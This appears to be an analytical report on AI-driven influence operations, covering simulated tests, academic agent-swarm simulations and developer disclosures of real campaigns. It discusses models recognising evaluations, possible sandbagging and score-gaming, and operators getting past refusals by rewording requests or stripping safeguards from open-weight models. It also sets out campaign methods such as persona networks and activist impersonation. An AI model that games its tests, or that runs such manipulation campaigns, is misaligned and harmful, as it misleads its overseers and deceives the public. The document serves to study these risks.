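In the test, Claude models play the people the campaign is trying to influence. Anthropic acknowledges that success with this audience may not carry over to a real one. The interpersonal half of Tier 2 is especially hard to test this way because it concerns whether someone comes to trust an account and whether a changed opinion lasts after the conversation ends. A simulated user can write that it has changed its mind, but the test cannot show whether a real person would vote differently or keep the new opinion.

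It is unclear which way this distorts the results. A Claude model may respond too readily to arguments written by another Claude model, since both learned from similar material and may share ideas about what is convincing. It may instead be more suspicious than most people, because it has been trained to recognise manipulation. Finding out requires comparing its reactions with those of people who saw the same posts.

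Getting people to see the posts is a separate problem. The agents in the AI Village often failed to find an audience, and the human-run Russian operation of 2016 mostly failed to find one too. A simulation needs a rule for who sees which posts, and a rule that shows them to too many people would make an ordinary campaign look successful.

The platforms are simulated too, which affects how much the test can show about tool use. Anthropic names bans and rate limits as obstacles, and an agent can usually notice these because an action stops working or returns an error. In earlier tests, agents were much worse at noticing a plausible result that was wrong. If the simulated platforms always accurately show what happened to a post, the test leaves out the silent failures that are hardest to handle. The agent also starts with tools built for agents to use, whereas on a real platform it may have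 to work through web pages that change without notice, or may lack a tool for the next step.

A more realistic test would need human participants, which is hard to do ethically. Researchers can't secretly discourage real citizens from voting, and people who agree to join a study of manipulation will be on their guard. One compromise would be to have volunteers discuss an invented election on a closed platform. Such a study could measure trust and lasting changes of belief, but it would provide little evidence of whether a campaign could attract attention from people who hadn't agreed to read it.

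### Whether models recognise the test

A model that recognises a simulation may behave differently in it. In its account of the influence test, Anthropic does not say whether the models recognised the simulation, but its other tests suggest that they often might. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of the transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests. The Institute argues that this makes test results alone a weaker basis for policy.

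Newer figures come from inspecting the models' internal states as well as their words. An automated investigator reviews each transcript, and a judge scores from 1 to 10 how far the model treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more means that this recognition was connected to a concrete choice by the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the share of transcripts scoring 6 or more was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. These figures don't continue the trend from the 29% for Mythos Preview, which was measured with a different method. They also come from behavioral tests, mostly of released models, and the rate in a simulated influence campaign could be higher or lower.

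Recognition matters for the influence test insofar as it changes the score, and cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of its effect on behaviour. In a test of ability, the usual worry is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. Sandbagging can't have lowered Mythos 5.1's scores by much, because they were within a few points of the maximum. It could matter more for Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, whose scores were lower, though there is no sign of it in the results.

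A model that recognizes it is being tested could also score higher as a result. It may try to guess what the scoring rules reward and focus on that instead of the audience. For example, it might write tidy campaign plans or produce the variety of personas a grader would look for. It may also take risks that a real operator would want it to avoid, since losing a simulated account has no consequences. With scores close to the maximum, inflated scores seem the more important possibility.

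Checking whether a model recognises that it is being tested is becoming harder. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 to be among the best models it had tested at controlling what appears in its extended thinking, the reasoning it writes before answering. Searching that reasoning for remarks about being tested might therefore miss some cases. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes as a limitation of its work on misalignment. A useful check for the influence test would be to vary how obviously artificial the simulation is, while keeping the task the same, and see whether the scores change.

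## Simulated networks of influence agents

Anthropic's test shows how well one model can run a campaign, but the company publishes little about how its simulated platforms work. Academic researchers have simulated networks of agents and described the rules of their simulations. Their agents coordinate readily and often reach most of the audience. But the simulated platforms don't ban anyone, and the audience is simulated too. The results are therefore better evidence of how agents behave together than of what a campaign could achieve among real people.

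### Evidence and forecasts about AI swarms

In January 2026, Schroeder and colleagues warned in *Science* about "malicious AI swarms". Such swarms would have lasting identities and memories, adapt quickly, and could work across platforms. One of their main worries is false consensus. If seemingly independent accounts in many communities express the same opinion, people may adopt it because they think most others hold it.

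Experiments support some steps in this argument. Language models have changed people's deep-seated beliefs in laboratory studies, and other research found that generative tools can increase propaganda output without making it less credible. The claims that one operator could run thousands of personas and that a swarm might test millions of message variations are forecasts, as are claims about what a swarm with these abilities would achieve. Schroeder and colleagues describe the harms to democracy as "conditional claims" that depend partly on how platforms rank and moderate posts. They recommend simulations because defenders can't see how a real swarm makes its decisions.

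Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, found no clear evidence as of October that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. They expect people and AI to share the work first, with people supplying local knowledge, judgement and access to accounts. They distinguish four levels of capability:

1. People use AI to write, translate or vary messages.
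2. People direct a network of AI personas with distinct identities.
3. Agents change their messages or targets in response to engagement, and coordinate across accounts with less supervision.
4. Agents also revise intermediate goals and reassign tasks to keep the campaign going.

They also caution against confusing coordination with autonomy.

### Coordination among ten agents

Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, studied how much agents need to know about each other before they coordinate. The team, mainly from the University of Southern California (USC) and the University of Naples, simulated a platform modelled on X with 50 agents, all using the model Llama 3.3 70B. Ten were operators who promoted a fictitious candidate and a campaign hashtag. The other 40 were ordinary users, half sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed,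 with profiles based on real Twitter accounts from the 2020 US election.

The operators worked under three conditions:

- **Common goal:** each operator knew the objective but not who else was working towards it.
- **Known teammates:** each operator also had a list of the others.
- **Joint planning:** every five rounds, the operators also reviewed how their posts had done and each made three recommendations. A separate agent combined these into five strategies for the group.

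| Measure | Common goal | Known teammates | Joint planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' re-shares that were of other operators' posts | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Operators' comments that were on other operators' posts | 48% | 63% | 65% |
| Overlap in what two operators re-shared (0 to 1) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Original posts containing the hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% |
| Re-shares by ordinary users per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
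| Comments by ordinary users per operator post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

Operators supported each other much more when they knew their teammates, and joint planning added little to that. Planning seemed to help the campaign spread, but each condition ran only three times. The share of original posts with the hashtag was 12 percentage points higher in the last condition than in the first, but its standard deviation across runs in the first condition was 19 points. The campaign did not reach a more varied audience in any condition.

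Orlando and colleagues conclude that revealing who shares a goal can produce nearly as much coordination as planning together, but their description of the experiment leaves some doubt. The main text says the operators received no explicit guidelines for coordinating, whereas an appendix says the prompt for the second condition added "explicit instructions for coordination". If the appendix is right, the operators may have supported each other because they were told to.

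In the first condition, operators didn't know who their teammates were, yet 82% of their re-shares were of each other's posts. Choosing at random would have given about 18% if all agents had posted equally often. The hashtag probably helped, since it marked the operators' posts and only they knew it at the start.

With only ten operators, nearly every possible connection soon formed, leaving little room for further differences to show. A larger network would be a better test. According to Ballon (2026), in *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns*, an article on the university's website, the researchers later ran 500 agents and found consistent results. The article gives no figures for that run.

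### Reach and belief change

Coordination matters to an operator only if it affects other people. Buitrago López, Montoro Aguilera and colleagues at the University of Murcia tried to measure such effects in *Execution and assessment of agentic influence operations in simulated social networks* (2026). They simulated networks of 1,000 agents in which attackers controlled between 0 and 45% of the accounts, and ran each setting five times. Fixed rules determined when and how accounts acted, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the attackers' posts and replies.

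They define reach as the share of ordinary agents that read at least one message from an attacker. To measure belief change, they had a language model play each agent the attackers had reached and answer five questions about the campaign's claim, once before the campaign and at four points during it. Its answers took into account the posts the agent had read.

| Strategy | Reach | Agreement with the claim |
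|---|---|---|
| Spread a new claim about immigration | Above 80% with 30% attackers, and nearly everyone with 45% | Fell without attackers; a few attackers slowed the fall, and larger numbers increased agreement |
| Amplify the dominant claim in a discussion of China, Europe and the United States | Usually above 80%, even with 4% attackers | Rose without attackers, and only slightly more with them |
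| Reply to posts that made the dominant claim about the war in Ukraine | Above 90% in four of five runs with 4% attackers | Rose without attackers, but fell with any number of them |

The results suggest that it is easier to be seen by joining an existing discussion than by starting a new one, and that being seen does not guarantee persuasion. However, each strategy was used on a different topic, so the replies may have been more persuasive either because replying is a better strategy or because the model's views on that topic were easier to change.

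The formal score for belief change has a problem too. It is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are:

JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ KL(*Q* ‖ *M*), where *M* = ½(*P* + *Q*)

*P* is the set of answers before the campaign and *Q* is the set afterwards. KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. Buitrago López and colleagues first normalise the answers, which presumably means scaling each set of five to add up to 1. Suppose an agent's belief in the claim is 0.2 on all five questions before the campaign and 0.8 afterwards. Once normalised, both sets become five values of 0.2, so the score is zero even though the agent has changed its mind. The score also can't distinguish a rise in belief from a fall. The results in the table are less affected, because they come from average belief values over time.

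### The IO Factory campaigns

Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *IO Factory*, simulated a longer campaign and left more of its decisions to a model. An AI manager gives private guidance to AI operators, who act through public accounts. The campaign has ten phases:

1. **Reconnaissance:** operators study the population.
2. **Narrative design:** the manager and operators develop messages.
3. **Infrastructure:** operators establish a presence on the platform.
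4. **Content production:** they begin to publish campaign material.
5. **Laundering:** they relay it through other accounts.
6. **Integration:** they bring it into wider conversations.
7. **Amplification:** they repeat and promote it.
8. **Absorption:** operators step back while the simulation records the effects.
9. **Adaptation:** the manager revises its guidance and can return the campaign to an earlier phase.
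10. **Evaluation:** the simulation produces the final results.

The main experiments had 10,000 simulated civilians and 1,000 operators, all using the open-weight model Gemma 4 31B. Each civilian had a persona, a place in the network of followers and a score from 0 to 10 for each opinion under study. Olejnik and colleagues ran each campaign 13 times and paired every run with one that had the same civilians but no operators. They calculated how much further opinion moved in the intended direction when the operators were present.

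One campaign tried to increase both support for eating insects and trust in Russia. Support for eating insects rose by 0.132 points more than in the paired runs, and trust in Russia by 0.130. The other campaign lowered trust in public institutions by 0.336 points. All three effects were statistically significant but small, at about 1 to 3% of the scale. A separate run with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operators showed that the software could handle a larger network.

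The size of these effects depends heavily on a formula that Olejnik and colleagues chose. When a civilian encounters a post that qualifies for measurement, the civilian's score changes by

Δ = *p* × *τ* × *u* × *r* × *λ* × *d* × *γ*

A language model reads the post and judges how persuasive it is (*p*) and how confident the model is in its reading (*γ*). The direction in which the post pushes opinion is *d*, and the civilian's trust in the source is *τ*. The weight *u* reflects how much that civilian's opinions move. The factor *r* shrinks when the civilian sees the same post again, and *λ* is the general rate of change for that opinion.

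If *p* and *τ* are both 0.5, *γ* is 0.8, *λ* is 0.1 and the other factors are 1, the post moves the civilian by 0.02 points. Setting *λ* to 0.2 would double that movement. The experiment can show that the campaign reached civilians with posts that the model judged relevant and persuasive, but not how far those posts would move a real person. Gemma also judged posts that Gemma had written, which raises the same doubt as Anthropic's use of Claude models as the audience for Claude.

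The comparison also doesn't show how much the agents' decisions mattered. The paired runs had no operators, so some or all of the effect could come from adding 1,000 accounts that pushed one view. Simple scripted accounts might have been as effective. A third set of runs with such accounts would help show what the manager and its adaptations added.

### What "fully autonomous" covers

In the blog post *How we built and ran the first fully autonomous information operation*, Olejnik says the experiment demonstrated that AI systems "can now operate the whole information campaign". Whether this is fair depends on how much of the campaign the software and the researchers had already determined.

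| Study | People set | Fixed code handled | The model handled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orlando and colleagues | The candidate, hashtag, team and condition | The feed, and a random draw that governed actions | Posts and comments, apparently which posts to re-share, and strategies in joint planning |
| Buitrago López and colleagues | The topic, audience, aim, strategy and number of attackers | When and how accounts acted, and who saw their posts | Text, and in two strategies also the choice of claim and which posts matched it |
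| Olejnik and colleagues | The opinions to change, the direction and the limits on actions | The order of phases, the feed, checks on actions and the belief formula | Messages, guidance, each choice among permitted actions, and judgements of posts |

Olejnik acknowledges that people set the target, direction and boundaries, but calls the system autonomous because the models then chose every action without human direction. By that definition, the label is reasonable for the decisions made inside the simulation. IO Factory fits Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues' description of agents that adapt a campaign with little supervision, and goes somewhat further by letting the manager return to an earlier phase.

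But a whole campaign also includes getting and keeping accounts, and dealing with actions that fail. IO Factory made these tasks much easier than they would be on a real platform. Its software could move the campaign to the next phase after a maximum number of steps, even if the current one had missed its target.

Four of IO Factory's seven authors, including Olejnik, also worked on the October paper that found no clear evidence of autonomous swarms operating at scale in the real world. The two papers are compatible because IO Factory is about a simulation. Someone who reads only the blog post's title could easily miss this, although the opening lines mention the simulated platform.

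The other teams describe their work differently. Buitrago López and colleagues call their operation "AI-enabled or hybrid" because people set its goals and chose its strategy. Luca Luceri, a co-author of the USC study, told Ballon that automated campaigns were "already technically possible", but noted that the study was only a simulation. The USC study is weaker evidence of autonomy than its main text suggests. It says the agents selected their own actions, but according to the appendix, a random number generator governed which actions took place and the model produced the content. The agents gave reasons for re-sharing particular posts, so the model probably chose whom to support, but it may have had little control over when to post.

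### Platforms where posts always go out

None of the three studies describes account bans, failed logins or lost accounts. In the Murcia study, the researchers insert the attackers' accounts into the network before the campaign starts, and the simulated platform has no moderation. IO Factory's platform software supplies the accounts. A controller can reject an action that breaks the experiment's rules, but every post it approves is published. Olejnik and colleagues leave moderation to future work. Anthropic's test is more demanding in this respect because it includes bans and rate limits.

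These assumptions remove the silent failures that cause trouble for agents elsewhere. An operator is never unsure whether a post went out, and never posts twice because of a timeout. IO Factory does allow for posts that nobody sees, since a post can have no effect until a civilian encounters it.

The IO Factory manager also receives summaries of how civilians' opinions are changing, taken directly from the simulation. No real operator could get this information. A real campaign can count likes, replies and followers, but these are poor evidence of what people believe. An agent that adapted to these counts might promote posts that attract attention without persuading anyone, or that mostly attract people who already agree.

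Attackers also make up a large share of the simulated accounts. In a 1,000-account network, 4% is 40 accounts, but on a platform with 100 million users it would be 4 million. IO Factory had one operator for every ten civilians, and about half of the civilians had some recorded interaction with an operator. In the Russian operation of 2016, by contrast, a small minority of users saw most of the content. Evidence on whether agents can keep real accounts open and find an audience has to come from campaigns on real platforms, such as those reported in September 2026.

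### Why simulated minds are weak evidence

The doubts about Anthropic's simulated audience apply to these studies too, and comparisons with real people support them. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) compared six models with 391 people in Britain. Each person gave an opinion on three topics, such as universal basic income, before and after reading three Reddit comments on each. The models predicted each person's final opinion from that person's profile, initial opinion and the same comments.

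Five of the six models showed no overall bias in one direction, but their predictions for individuals were off by an average of 0.64 to 0.82 points on a five-point scale. The exception was Llama 3.3 70B, the model in the USC study, which was off by 0.90. The models changed their opinions more often than people did, but by smaller amounts, and most of them gave too few extreme answers. Their rankings of which comments were most convincing had almost no relation to people's.

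The models did much worse when they had to infer people's initial opinions from age, education, personality and similar details, and all six failed to reproduce people's final opinions. This is a serious problem for the Murcia study, where a model generated each agent's initial opinion from such a profile. Pohl and colleagues also warn that errors may build up over many rounds, as simulated opinions drift further from those of real people.

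Models also differ from people in what persuades them. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested eight models on 3,016 pairs of replies from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and say which replies changed it. One reply in each pair had changed the poster's mind and the other had not. The models judged each reply separately and were wrong 41 to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People were more often persuaded by replies that brought in new material, while models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post.

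The choice of model can therefore make a campaign look strong or weak. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller relative of the model in the Murcia study, accepted about 75% of the replies that had failed to persuade anyone, while GLM-4.7 rejected about 62% of those that had succeeded. A simulated audience that behaves like Gemini would probably exaggerate persuasion, and one that behaves like GLM might miss it. Chen and colleagues also found that the models agreed with each other much more than with people, so repeating a simulation with several models does not remove the mismatch with human audiences.

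Even the central claim about false consensus, that several coordinated accounts persuade people more than one account does, is hard to confirm in simulations. Usman and Williamson (2026), in *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, compared four coordinated accounts with a single account. Each simulated user saw the same number of hostile posts in both cases, so greater exposure could not explain a difference. On a scale from −3 to +3, the coordinated accounts moved opinion 0.057 points more than the single account among four smaller models, and 0.040 points less among three larger ones. Neither difference was statistically significant.

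This doesn't show that false consensus is harmless. The models were all fairly small, the topics all concerned platform policy, and simulated users may not care about fitting in the way people do. Real campaigns can use extra accounts to reach more people or to address different groups. None of the three influence simulations separates these advantages from the effect of apparent agreement, so they can't show whether a crowd of AI personas would persuade people better than a single account with the same reach.

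## Influence operations found by AI developers

Real influence operations have to find accounts and an audience, which a simulation supplies. Much of the public evidence on how operators use AI for this comes from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies can examine the prompts people send to their models, and they publish reports on some of the operations they shut down. In most of these cases, people planned the campaign and distributed it, and used models to write or edit text. A few operators automated much more, but their campaigns did not spread the furthest.

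### A hundred personas for hire

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a business that promoted political views for clients in several countries. It ran more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook, each with its own persona and political leaning. Claude decided whether a persona should like, share, comment on or ignore a real user's post, depending on what the client wanted. Claude also wrote the comments in a suitable language, kept the personas consistent, wrote prompts for image generators and judged the resulting images.

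Other software had to show Claude each post and then carry out the like or comment through a logged-in account. The clients' interests determined the political aims. The operator built the system and kept a separate set of narratives for each client. Anthropic calls this kind of use semi-autonomous. It is unclear whether anyone reviewed Claude's choices before the accounts acted on them.

This design can tolerate unreliable tools. If one in ten likes fails to register, a persona looks slightly less active and nobody notices. A campaign that depends on one announcement appearing at the right moment fails if the tool doesn't post it on time.

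The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their content went viral. That count measures the network's activity rather than its influence, since a persona can like a stranger's post without the stranger paying attention. Anthropic says the operator sought long-term engagement with moderate political views rather than viral posts. The narratives resembled those of state-affiliated campaigns, but Anthropic could not confirm a link to any state.

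### Dark Clark

Eighteen months later, on October 8, 2026, OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, which describes two operations that used AI in more ordinary ways. OpenAI calls them "Dark Clark" and "Bogus Bylines". Both hid their origin behind people or organisations that looked independent.

Dark Clark was run from Russia and mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), its operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors. This saved them office work but did little for the campaign itself. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, thinks it also helped get them caught.

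The operators also ran a fake think tank, the Social Research Center, through an invented person named Mia Clark. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the center presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. It recruited local researchers who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Much of what it published was their original work, so people did most of the work on this part of the operation, with little help from AI.

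For some of the forgeries, the operators used ChatGPT more directly, to help create supposedly leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings. Some of this material appeared online, and Antoniuk reports that fact-checkers and officials responded to at least some of the false claims.

The operation's most far-reaching success was a hoax in Peru. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) dates it to May 2026, when the operators claimed to have used a fake email address to pose as a regional education authority. They persuaded some schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. The Peruvian outlet Extra reported that one school had held one. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right Polish member of the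 European Parliament suggested banning anyone who professed support for Bandera from entering the country.

The hoax depended on schools believing a false identity. Real people then spread the story because a real event had taken place.

### Bogus Bylines

*Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) describes an operation based in Iran that invented seven authors. A small newspaper in Florida published an opinion column under the name of one of them, a supposed freelance writer called Ervin B. Hoskins, warning Americans about the consequences of the war with Iran.

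The operators used ChatGPT to polish long articles and write pitch letters to editors. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles published or republished under the seven names in about a dozen outlets. They dated from July 2025 to October 2026, an average of six or seven a month. One freelance writer could keep up that pace without AI, so volume was probably not the main benefit of using it. Linvill told NPR that ChatGPT gave the operators language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which a similar Iranian operation would have found much harder to achieve a few years ago.

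Hoskins posted in the community section of Daily Kos, a progressive American site, where anyone can sign up and staff don't review posts beforehand. At Middle East Monitor, a British site, NBC News counted at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors. OpenAI does not name the outlets, but Antoniuk reports that one had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. The number of people who read the articles could be far smaller.

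ChatGPT also produced batches of comments in English and Persian, which drew relatively few likes, views or replies. The invented authors had social media accounts too. Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) notes that one of the names, Michael Harrison, had already appeared in March, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign. When a social media platform closes an account, the person's newspaper byline stays up until the outlet removes it, as Middle East Monitor has since done with its author pages.

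OpenAI thought the operation looked like a commercial one working for hire, but could not identify who was behind it.

### The most automated cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes nine influence operations that used Claude. Two of them, a fake-news network in Bangladesh and a campaign aimed at Iranians, automated an unusual amount of the work.

One person in a rural district of Bangladesh ran a fake-news network supporting the Awami League, a party that had lost power in 2024. The operator wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". A custom program sent Claude requests for fixed batches of 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image prompts. The network produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, which implies about 100 batches. The material then passed through cloud folders and was turned into audio and video, and another script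 scheduled the videos for YouTube a month or more ahead.

Anthropic says the network ran semi-autonomously with minimal human oversight. It was highly automated, but mostly through ordinary scripting, and it had little autonomy. The program requested the same kinds of material each time, and there is no sign that Claude received information about viewers' reactions or chose what to try next. A schedule fixed a month ahead would also have made it hard to respond to events.

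The operators left more decisions to Claude in the campaign aimed at Iranians. Anthropic linked this campaign to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an opposition group in exile. The operators shared an agent platform whose memory files held approved sources, banned words and rules for managing accounts. These instructions let the agent keep producing content without someone directing each session. A separate automated system coordinated when networks of Instagram accounts posted.

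The agent also impersonated a real activist. It read about 8,400 of the activist's Telegram posts to learn his style, then held live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know AI was involved. The impersonating accounts sent an invented news headline to more than 30 contacts at once. The operation analysed about 52,000 archived messages from the conversations to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran.

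These were conversations with real people, which Anthropic's simulated campaigns could not include, but the company does not report whether the contacts grew to trust the agent more or changed their opinions. It calls the account "AI-assisted", so it is unclear how often a person stepped in. People were closely involved elsewhere in the operation, where a committee approved content and reviewers passed it up to managers.

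The table sets out who did what in the five operations. A dash means that the division of work is unclear.

| Stage | 2025 service | Dark Clark | Bogus Bylines | Bangladesh network | MEK-linked campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | – | Local researchers | – | – | Software collected posts from over 500 channels |
| Personas and accounts | Claude kept the personas consistent | People ran "Mia Clark" | People invented the authors and opened accounts | One person rotated 29 Claude accounts | Claude imitated a real activist |
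| Content | Claude | Mostly people; ChatGPT helped with forgeries | People, with ChatGPT revising articles | Claude wrote; other software made video | Claude wrote; a committee approved |
| Distribution | Claude chose what to like and share; software acted | People deceived schools and recruited staff | People approached editors with letters by ChatGPT | A script scheduled videos | Software timed posts; staff ran media outlets |
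| Replies | Claude chose when to comment and wrote the text | – | ChatGPT wrote comments | – | Claude held conversations |
| Measurement | – | People reported results, using ChatGPT | People reported results, using ChatGPT | – | – |
| Adjustment | – | – | – | – | People updated the agent's instructions |

The least is known about measurement and adjustment, the stages at which whoever runs an operation learns whether it is working. The available evidence suggests that the measurements are poor. Dark Clark's operators took credit for events they had not caused. Another operation in Anthropic's report, a commercial platform aimed at Malaysian voters, had dashboards that counted likes and views from its own fake accounts. An agent using such figures to adjust a campaign could conclude that the campaign was succeeding when no real person had seen it.

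### How far the operations spread

Both companies rate operations on the Breakout Scale, which uses six categories to measure how far content spreads. Category One content stays within one community on one platform. Content in higher categories has reached more platforms or a wider public. OpenAI placed Dark Clark in Category Five because the Peruvian hoax drew a public response from a politician. It was the first operation OpenAI had disrupted at that level.

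| Operation | Category | Main route to an audience |
|---|---|---|
| Dark Clark | Five | A hoax on schools that news outlets and a politician took up |
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Four | Daily broadcasts on an FM radio station |
| Bangladesh network | Three | Videos on several platforms |
| MEK-linked campaign | Two | The movement's own media and supporting accounts |
| French advertising agency's network | Two | About 70 fake news sites and more than 300 X accounts |
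| Kenyan political campaign | One | Batches of 50 posts for X |

Producing more material did not bring a wider audience. The French agency's network used Claude to write or rewrite at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and most of those Anthropic identified drew little visible engagement. Dark Clark reached a higher category with one hoax. Similarly, in the campaigns OpenAI investigated, false stories placed in established media appeared to reach more people than fake social media accounts did. In Anthropic's cases, operations reached the most real people through state media, which already had listeners and viewers.

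The ratings are a rough guide because they measure spread rather than persuasion, and one incident can determine a whole operation's rating. A politician's reaction is also easier to find than a change of opinion among thousands of readers. The Bangladesh network received a Category Three rating because matching videos appeared on several platforms, although Anthropic found no evidence that they reached an audience beyond the channels that carried them.

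### Why people stayed involved

The clearest reason operators kept people involved is that they wanted control. The MEK-linked campaign's agent could work without direction in each session, but a committee still approved content. In Kenya, people decided the core messages before using Claude to make the posts sound more natural. Dark Clark's operators had to account for their work to superiors. An operation that serves a political movement or a paying client has good reason to check what it publishes, even if its tools are reliable.

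Some of the work also needed people. The false think tank used local researchers to interview experts, and the Central African operation used a radio station with staff. An operation that Anthropic traced to officials in the United Arab Emirates wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council. It is less clear that Bogus Bylines needed people, because offering an article to an editor takes only an email account, and the agents in the AI Village were already emailing strangers in 2025. An agent could have handled at least part of that correspondence, and the operators may not have tried to automate it.

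Adding a model to an existing operation may also have been easier than replacing its staff. People working for Russian state media used Claude as a sub-editor in newsrooms that already had editors, sources and broadcast channels. OpenAI wrote that the two operations it reported "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

Refusals also kept people involved, though they reflect a model's willingness rather than its reliability. Claude refused a request from the Central African operation to name real individuals as militants, and the operator switched to claims from anonymous sources. The Malaysian platform's operator responded to refusals by negotiating milder wording. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes another operation in which ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on the Chinese dissident Li Ying. Getting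 around a refusal takes judgement about what to ask for next, which a person supplied in the Malaysian and Central African cases.

There is much less evidence about whether operations still needed people because their tools were unreliable. The developers' accounts don't give rates of failed posts, duplicated messages or lost log-ins. Anthropic says it can't see an operation once the campaign is live, so it would usually miss a video that never appeared or a comment posted from the wrong account. There are signs that operators had difficulty keeping accounts. For example, the Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts to avoid limits and detection. But this shows that developers were enforcing their rules, not that the model made mistakes. Operators' own logs of how often actions failed and how long staff spent fixing them would be much better evidence.

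### Which operations developers find

OpenAI and Anthropic can report only operations that used their models and that they detected, and they choose which of those to publish. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel ones it has found, not typical misuse. Nine operations in one report are therefore weak evidence of how many exist or how automated most of them are.

Careless operators are also easier to identify. The people behind three Iranian state-aligned accounts used VPNs to hide their location but repeatedly named their institutions and roles in conversations with Claude. Dark Clark's operators described their deceptions in reports written with ChatGPT. A more disciplined group might use the same models without leaving such clear evidence.

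A developer that detects an operation may see only part of it. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), OpenAI warns that operators may use different models at different points in their work. Anthropic found the Kenyan operation after OpenAI tipped it off about repeat offenders on OpenAI's platform. The Bangladeshi operator's image prompts probably went to another company's model. Two operations that the companies reported separately may also be linked. Anthropic tied its Central African case to Politology, a Russian influence organisation once part of the Wagner Group, and OpenAI found evidence suggesting that Dark Clark was also connected to Politology.

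Early detection can make operations look less effective than they would have been if they had continued. Anthropic shut down the French agency's network before it could build a real audience, so its low engagement does not show what it might have achieved with another year. However, many of its articles had been online for months and had attracted little interest.

AI developers' reports could overstate or understate how autonomous influence operations are. A highly automated operation may send thousands of similar requests, which makes it easier to notice, so such operations could be overrepresented. But an operator with the skill to automate a whole campaign may also know to avoid companies that monitor prompts. A campaign run entirely on an open-weight model, on the operator's own computers, would leave no prompts for any developer to find. None of Anthropic's influence cases involved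 its Fable or Mythos models, so those cases are weak evidence of what its strongest models could do for an operator.

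## The agent-run campaigns reported in September 2026

On September 18, 2026, The New York Times reported that groups linked to Iran and China, and two private companies in Israel, had used agents to run influence campaigns. They had built the agents on Chinese open-weight models rather than a commercial developer's models. The best evidence comes from one of the Israeli companies, IntelEye, whose co-founder says it gave agents control of social media accounts. The evidence that agents ran the campaigns linked to Iran and China comes mainly from anonymous US officials. No one has shown that any of the campaigns changed opinions.

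### What officials and researchers reported

According to the Express Tribune's summary of the investigation, *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026), operators deployed hundreds of agents, which set up networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok. The agents then filled the accounts with posts about politics and current events, and coordinated their messages. US intelligence agencies, technology companies and security researchers traced the activity to its sources.

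News outlets differ on how much the agents did. In the Express Tribune, officials and researchers describe some of the first known cases in which agents ran "nearly the entire process" of a campaign. The Jerusalem Post's *China, Iran, Israeli groups weaponize AI* (2026) attributes every stage to the agents. The Israeli news site Ynet calls the campaigns fully autonomous, but two sentences later it describes them as almost free of human involvement. "Nearly" is the safer word because people at IntelEye bought the accounts its agents used.

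Reports also differ on which safeguards the operators got around. According to Ynet, they removed the models' built-in protections against creating fake profiles and manipulating people. The Jerusalem Post instead describes changes that let agents evade platforms' checks for verifying users. A model that no longer refuses may still be unable to get an account past those checks. It is unclear whether every operator had to remove protections. IntelEye's co-founder, Maor Sellek, described its work with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek as a study of models "with insufficient safeguards", which suggests the original protections may have been weak.

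The *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, was published a month before the investigation. It describes automated systems that produce and distribute content "with minimal human intervention per unit of output". The Jerusalem Post's quotation leaves out "per unit of output". Meta's description is easy to misread, as is Anthropic's 10% limit on human oversight, because humans who do a small share of the work can still make all the important decisions.

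### The campaigns compared

| Campaign | Intended audience | Known scale | Platforms' response | Known human work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, state-backed | Americans | Nearly 80,000 followers | Meta removed 35 accounts that closely match the description | – |
| China, state-backed | – | – | – | – |
| IntelEye, private company | Israelis before the October 2026 election | 10,000 accounts bought, about 1,000 working | Meta removed most of the linked accounts | Buying the accounts and handing them to agents |
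| Second Israeli company | – | – | – | – |

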